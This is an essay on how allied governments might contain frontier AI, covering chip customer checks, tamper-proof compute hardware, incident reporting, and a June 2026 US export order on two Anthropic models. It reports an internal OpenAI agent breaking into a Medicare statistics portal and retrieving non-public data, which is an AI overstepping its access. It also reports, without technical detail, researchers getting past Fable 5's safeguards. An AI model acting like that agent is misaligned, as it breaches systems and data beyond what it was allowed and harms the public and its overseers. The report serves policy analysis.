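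To learn who uses rented chips, someone has to check the customers of the companies that rent them out. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia now demands these lists before it allocates chips to neoclouds. This information matters because the American rule on remote access requires a licence once a foreign data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s' worth. In a large data centre, only the customer records would show whether Chinese companies were using that much.

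But those records are commercially sensitive, and Nvidia has its own business reasons for wanting them. A neocloud may not want its supplier to know which customers are growing fastest, and its government may not want a foreign company to hold a list of everyone who rents compute in the country. An independent auditor could check the list and report only whether Chinese customers exceeded the limit.

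The checks also burden honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer reseller with a base in Malaysia, said that customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but was still willing to use the software if it helped his customers get chips.

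These checks are also one-sided. Foreign companies report to an American supplier and an American regulator, while their governments get no comparable information about American data centres. A supplier state could reasonably ask to see some of the results in return for helping with inspections on its territory.

Some governments also fear that Washington might be able to switch off a chip that can report its location. In July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed American experts. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or chips that work only in certain places. The clause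 answers the objection to this bill, but an ally might still worry about what a later Congress would add.

### Hardware that proves compliance

More ambitious hardware could verify what a chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the work without revealing the data. The processors in a data centre could combine their records to confirm, for example, that a developer had used less than an agreed amount of compute to train a model, without disclosing the exact amount.

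The same hardware could protect weights by encrypting them before they left a chip and letting only certain other chips decrypt them. A developer could then run its model in an allied country while keeping the host from copying it or removing its safeguards, and the host could use the model without showing the developer its data. If this worked, a country's general carelessness would matter less, because a thief who copied the encrypted file could not run the model.

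Petrie and colleagues say some version is feasible, but early ones may have to compromise on security. The case would have to withstand a hostile state with physical possession of the chip, and every party would have to trust the factories that made it. Proving a chip's identity is a related difficulty. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* identifies chips by physical differences between them instead of by a stored key. The method correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

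The sovereignty objection is much stronger here than for location checks. The processor could enforce rules as well as verify compliance, and might block a chip whose owner had not installed an update for three months. Whoever controlled the updates could shut down an ally's data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest publishing the design so that anyone can audit it, and say that the owner or a group of states could control the rules. If each ally had a veto over changes, none could impose a new rule on the others, but the least willing ally could block any tightening, as in CoCom.

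### A duty to report

Some incidents will get through however well allies check one another, and the company responsible may be the only one to know. This happened to Australia in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the case using emails and text messages released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

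OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The break-in thus went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least another 29 before telling the agency.

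A duty to report could have shortened the 29 days, but only better monitoring would have reduced the 54. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The delay matters even if OpenAI did not mean to conceal anything. If someone had stolen a model's weights on 19 June and notice had taken as long to arrive, about two thirds of a four-month lead would have gone before the allies could start repairing their defences.

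Australia has not yet settled what companies must report. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, but the relevant one asks it only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes it. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, but an Australian law might not cover a theft from an American data centre that endangered Australians without touching any computer in Australia. To cover such a theft, the allies would need to promise to warn one another, with a short deadline and a contact who is always on duty.

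A member will keep quiet about its lapses if reporting them brings the full penalty. If the penalty for a hidden lapse is 43.6 and the chance of discovery is 25%, C expects to lose 10.9 by staying silent, so it has reason to report only if the penalty for a reported lapse is no higher than 10.9. Setting the reduced penalty at 10.9 does not encourage carelessness, because it cancels what C gained by dropping back to 2. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the general argument about self-reporting in law enforcement in 1994.

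Security services may still refuse to describe how a thief got in, since that could help the next one. A member could leave this out of its first warning and report only which model or chips it had lost, and when.

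## Choosing who belongs and who holds the models

The other allies could leave a careless ally out of the group instead of paying, threatening or inspecting it. Leaving it out improves containment only if it then has nothing left to leak.

If C's only role is to store copies of model weights and it deletes them, its level of care no longer matters, and A and B can settle at 6, the lower of their preferred levels. C still benefits from the containment without contributing to it. But if A and B expel C and it keeps its copies, thieves can still steal them from C, and the level stays at 2.

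| | Containment | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is a member and holds weights | 2 | 22 | 10 | 2 | 34 |
| C leaves but keeps its weights | 2 | 22 | 10 | 2 | 34 |
| C deletes its weights | 6 | 54 | 18 | 12 | 84 |

The total of 84 is higher than the 66.7 at the joint optimum for three holders because C has no costs. C gains 10 by deleting its copies, so it should agree to do so unless the copies are worth more than 10 to it. In that case A, which gains 32, could pay C quite a lot to agree.

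Expulsion can also do harm. Exclusive access to frontier models could raise C's benefit from containment from 2 to 5, which would also raise the group's level of containment. If A later withdrew that access while C still had chipmaking machines to sell, C's benefit would fall back to 2. A would lose 25.5 and B would lose 7.5.

An expelled state may also build its own systems. In the earlier example of four sites with yearly theft risks of 1%, 1%, 1% and 20%, removing the copy from the careless site cuts the total risk from 22.4% to 3%. If the state hosting that site then develops an equally dangerous model and guards it just as badly, the risk returns to 22.4%. If the chance of that is one in four, the risk is 7.8%, so removing the copy is still worthwhile.

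Membership involves several decisions. A state can promise to control its exports, let its people use a model, or store the weights, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, a British hospital can use an American model without any British data centre holding a copy.

### When a small club beats a large one

A small club is usually better for storing weights. Suppose the allies would lose 300 in total from a theft. Another copy at a site with a 1% yearly risk of theft adds about 3 to their expected yearly losses, while a copy at a site with a 20% risk adds almost 60. The allies should allow the extra copy only if its benefits exceed the added expected loss, for example because it keeps a hospital network running when a cable fails.

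Chip controls work better with many members because leaks of compute add up. A country that checks only half of its suspicious shipments still stops some chips, and it would probably stop fewer outside the group. For controls on chipmaking machines, the group can be a single country if that country is the only seller of an essential machine, as the Netherlands is.

Large groups also find it harder to agree. If each member has an independent 5% chance of vetoing a new control, the control passes 70% of the time in a group of seven, the size of CoCom when it began. It passes 42% of the time with CoCom's final 17 members, and only 12% of the time with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. A large group could avoid this by giving up unanimity, but a government that lost a vote might then ignore the result.

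### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States shut every ally out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

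On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

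A report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the flaw made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

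Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique had revealed some software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. When the company gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that remained freely available. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in playing down the problem. But the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little evidence for the government's description. If Anthropic was right about Kimi, withholding Fable 5 did not stop a hostile state from obtaining anything in Amazon's report.

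The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 companies and institutions, all American, regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after a security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

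By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government more early access to its models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. It could presumably have made similar changes while allied users kept their access, if it and the government had agreed on how serious the flaw was.

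### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires a licence when goods might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm knew of no precedent for using the second provision against every foreigner.

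It was also unclear whether a model's answer to a prompt counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export, provided the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

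The government could reply that giving customers access to a model amounts to giving away the technology, because they can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this doubtful. The rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

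Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority was plausible but uncertain. Export law fits model weights best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly have stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing them, and the company might have needed some of those researchers to fix the flaw. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports, which would favour the government.

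No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

### How allied governments reacted

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but that did not secure the country continued access to the model.

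The European Union had negotiated with Anthropic for weeks over Mythos. The company offered access in early June, and the order removed it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that a European Commission spokesperson agreed such models raised serious security concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission could still use a cyber model from OpenAI, because the order covered only Anthropic.

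Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against dependence, saying "It is never a good idea to have one option," in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). At the G7 summit that week, President Macron of France led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Shamir (2026) reports in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for AI that Europe controls itself.

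About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Washington to lift the order because it kept defenders from finding and repairing flaws. Defenders in allied countries are among the people containment is supposed to protect.

The order had a narrow effect on containment. It took a model away from its users, which can limit misuse and distillation, but it didn't remove any copies of the weights from poorly secured sites. It also gave allies a reason to develop their own models, and each new frontier developer would hold another set of dangerous weights. Allies are unlikely to reach the frontier soon, since Britain's fund for home-grown AI developers is worth £500 million and the largest training runs cost billions of dollars. Allied firms are more likely to turn to Chinese open-weight models, which would add no new secret weights to protect.

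Access remained uncertain after the order ended. Anthropic resumed plans to offer Mythos to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. But in September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* suggested that Britain's testers had lost early access to a newer version.

### Sorting countries into tiers

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had tried to settle access in advance by sorting the world's countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain and all the main chip suppliers, were in the first tier and could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none.

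Most countries were in the middle tier. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips by the end of 2027, or twice as many if its government agreed to align its export controls and technology security with America's. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for larger amounts. The rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, with exceptions for the top tier.

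The doubled allowance resembles the conditional payment that theory recommends, because a country got more chips for taking more care. But the rule gave the 18 favoured allies no similar reason to improve, even though they made the most sensitive equipment. It also divided the European Union, placing Germany but not Poland in the top tier, even though goods normally move between them without customs checks.

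The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Mayer Brown calls the result a policy of non-enforcement, and Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing the controls on models. In June 2026 the government therefore had no working system for deciding which foreigners could have a model, and its order treated Britain the same as Russia.

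The same administration has built a looser group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration at or soon after the launch in December 2025. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. The European Union and several European governments signed in late June, while the order still shut them out of Mythos 5.

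Pax Silica's declaration is not legally binding. Members promise to cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology, but the declaration sets no required level of care and no penalty for falling short. It could still help containment indirectly. If members develop sources of gallium and rare earths outside China, China will find it harder to pressure the least willing ally into loosening its controls.

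### Sharing reviews, chips or a laboratory

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an American agency, established by law, to review the security of frontier models and order remedies in proportion to the danger. Allies could eventually join through *mutual recognition*, with each country accepting the others' reviews. Rasser argues that the risk of capture by companies or politicians is already greater without such an agency, since in June one company's unverified claims about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown.

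Mutual recognition would spare developers from repeating tests in every country, and an ally could earn trust by reviewing well. But it would create a weakest link among the reviewers. If a Dutch review caught 95% of serious flaws and another ally's caught 70%, a developer with something to hide would apply to the other ally, and every member would have to accept the result. The allies would need a common minimum standard and the right to stop recognising a lax reviewer.

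Belfield (2024) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, modelling his proposals partly on the control of nuclear technology. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a registry that gives every chip a unique number. Random audits and records of each change of owner would follow, and the chips themselves might later contain security features.

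Access to chips would be a reward that sellers could withhold from one careless country at a time. This threat would be weaker against a state that makes the chips, such as Taiwan. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will continue to require huge amounts of compute. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, changed that.

Belfield's other proposal for allies is a joint project led by the United States, with companies as partners. It would begin as a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. It would train models at a few heavily guarded facilities. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to large companies or single states.

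A joint project could change the aggregation rule for securing model weights. At a shared site, A could pay for guards that C didn't want, so the members' efforts would add up. Moving the weights from the four sites to one with a 1% risk would cut the total risk from 22.4% to 1%, though the 1% is optimistic because a single site would attract more attacks. Staff would also come from every member country, and a spy recruited in the least careful country could still steal the model.

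Persuading Washington to share control is harder. Chatham House observes that the Trump administration prefers deals with one country at a time. American companies lead the field, so the United States would be giving allies a say over technology it now controls alone. In return, it would have fewer places to guard, and its allies would have less reason to build rival models.

### A new CoCom?

Some experts want a formal successor to CoCom. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at CSET, argued for one in *COCOM's daughter?* (2022). They said today's arrangements exist mainly to stop the spread of weapons and so are poorly suited to controlling strategically important civilian technology. Russia's membership of some of them makes agreement harder still. Wolf and Weinstein proposed a new arrangement among close allies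 that produce the technology, backed by stronger national laws.

Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that allies agree on only a narrow range of controls and that even this agreement is fragile. It depends on Washington keeping the list short and not punishing foreign firms, and they doubt that Washington will do either for long. The Biden administration promised strict controls on a few technologies, a "high fence" around a "small yard", but the list soon grew. Controls tend to expand because military and civilian technology overlap, governments use controls to punish unrelated conduct, and American politicians compete to look tough on China. The Pentagon's 1976 report on know-how even argued for restricting ordinary commercial computers because they gave the Soviet Union "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

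Both pairs think Wassenaar is too weak, but they disagree about why allies fall short. If the obstacles are outdated laws and a badly designed forum, a new institution could move a group from 1 to 2, which all its members prefer. If the allies want different things, the institution would leave them at 2 unless it also brought payments or penalties. The record since 2022 mostly supports Lind and Mastanduno, because allies were slow to use legal powers they already had.

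However, their evidence comes mainly from goods that firms want to sell. An ally that guards model weights spends money but loses few exports, so a small agreement on securing weights might avoid many of the quarrels that weakened CoCom. If a successor to CoCom gave allies votes, they would also have a say in American exceptions, such as the sale of H200 chips to China, which would make the agreement more attractive to the Dutch but probably less so to Washington.
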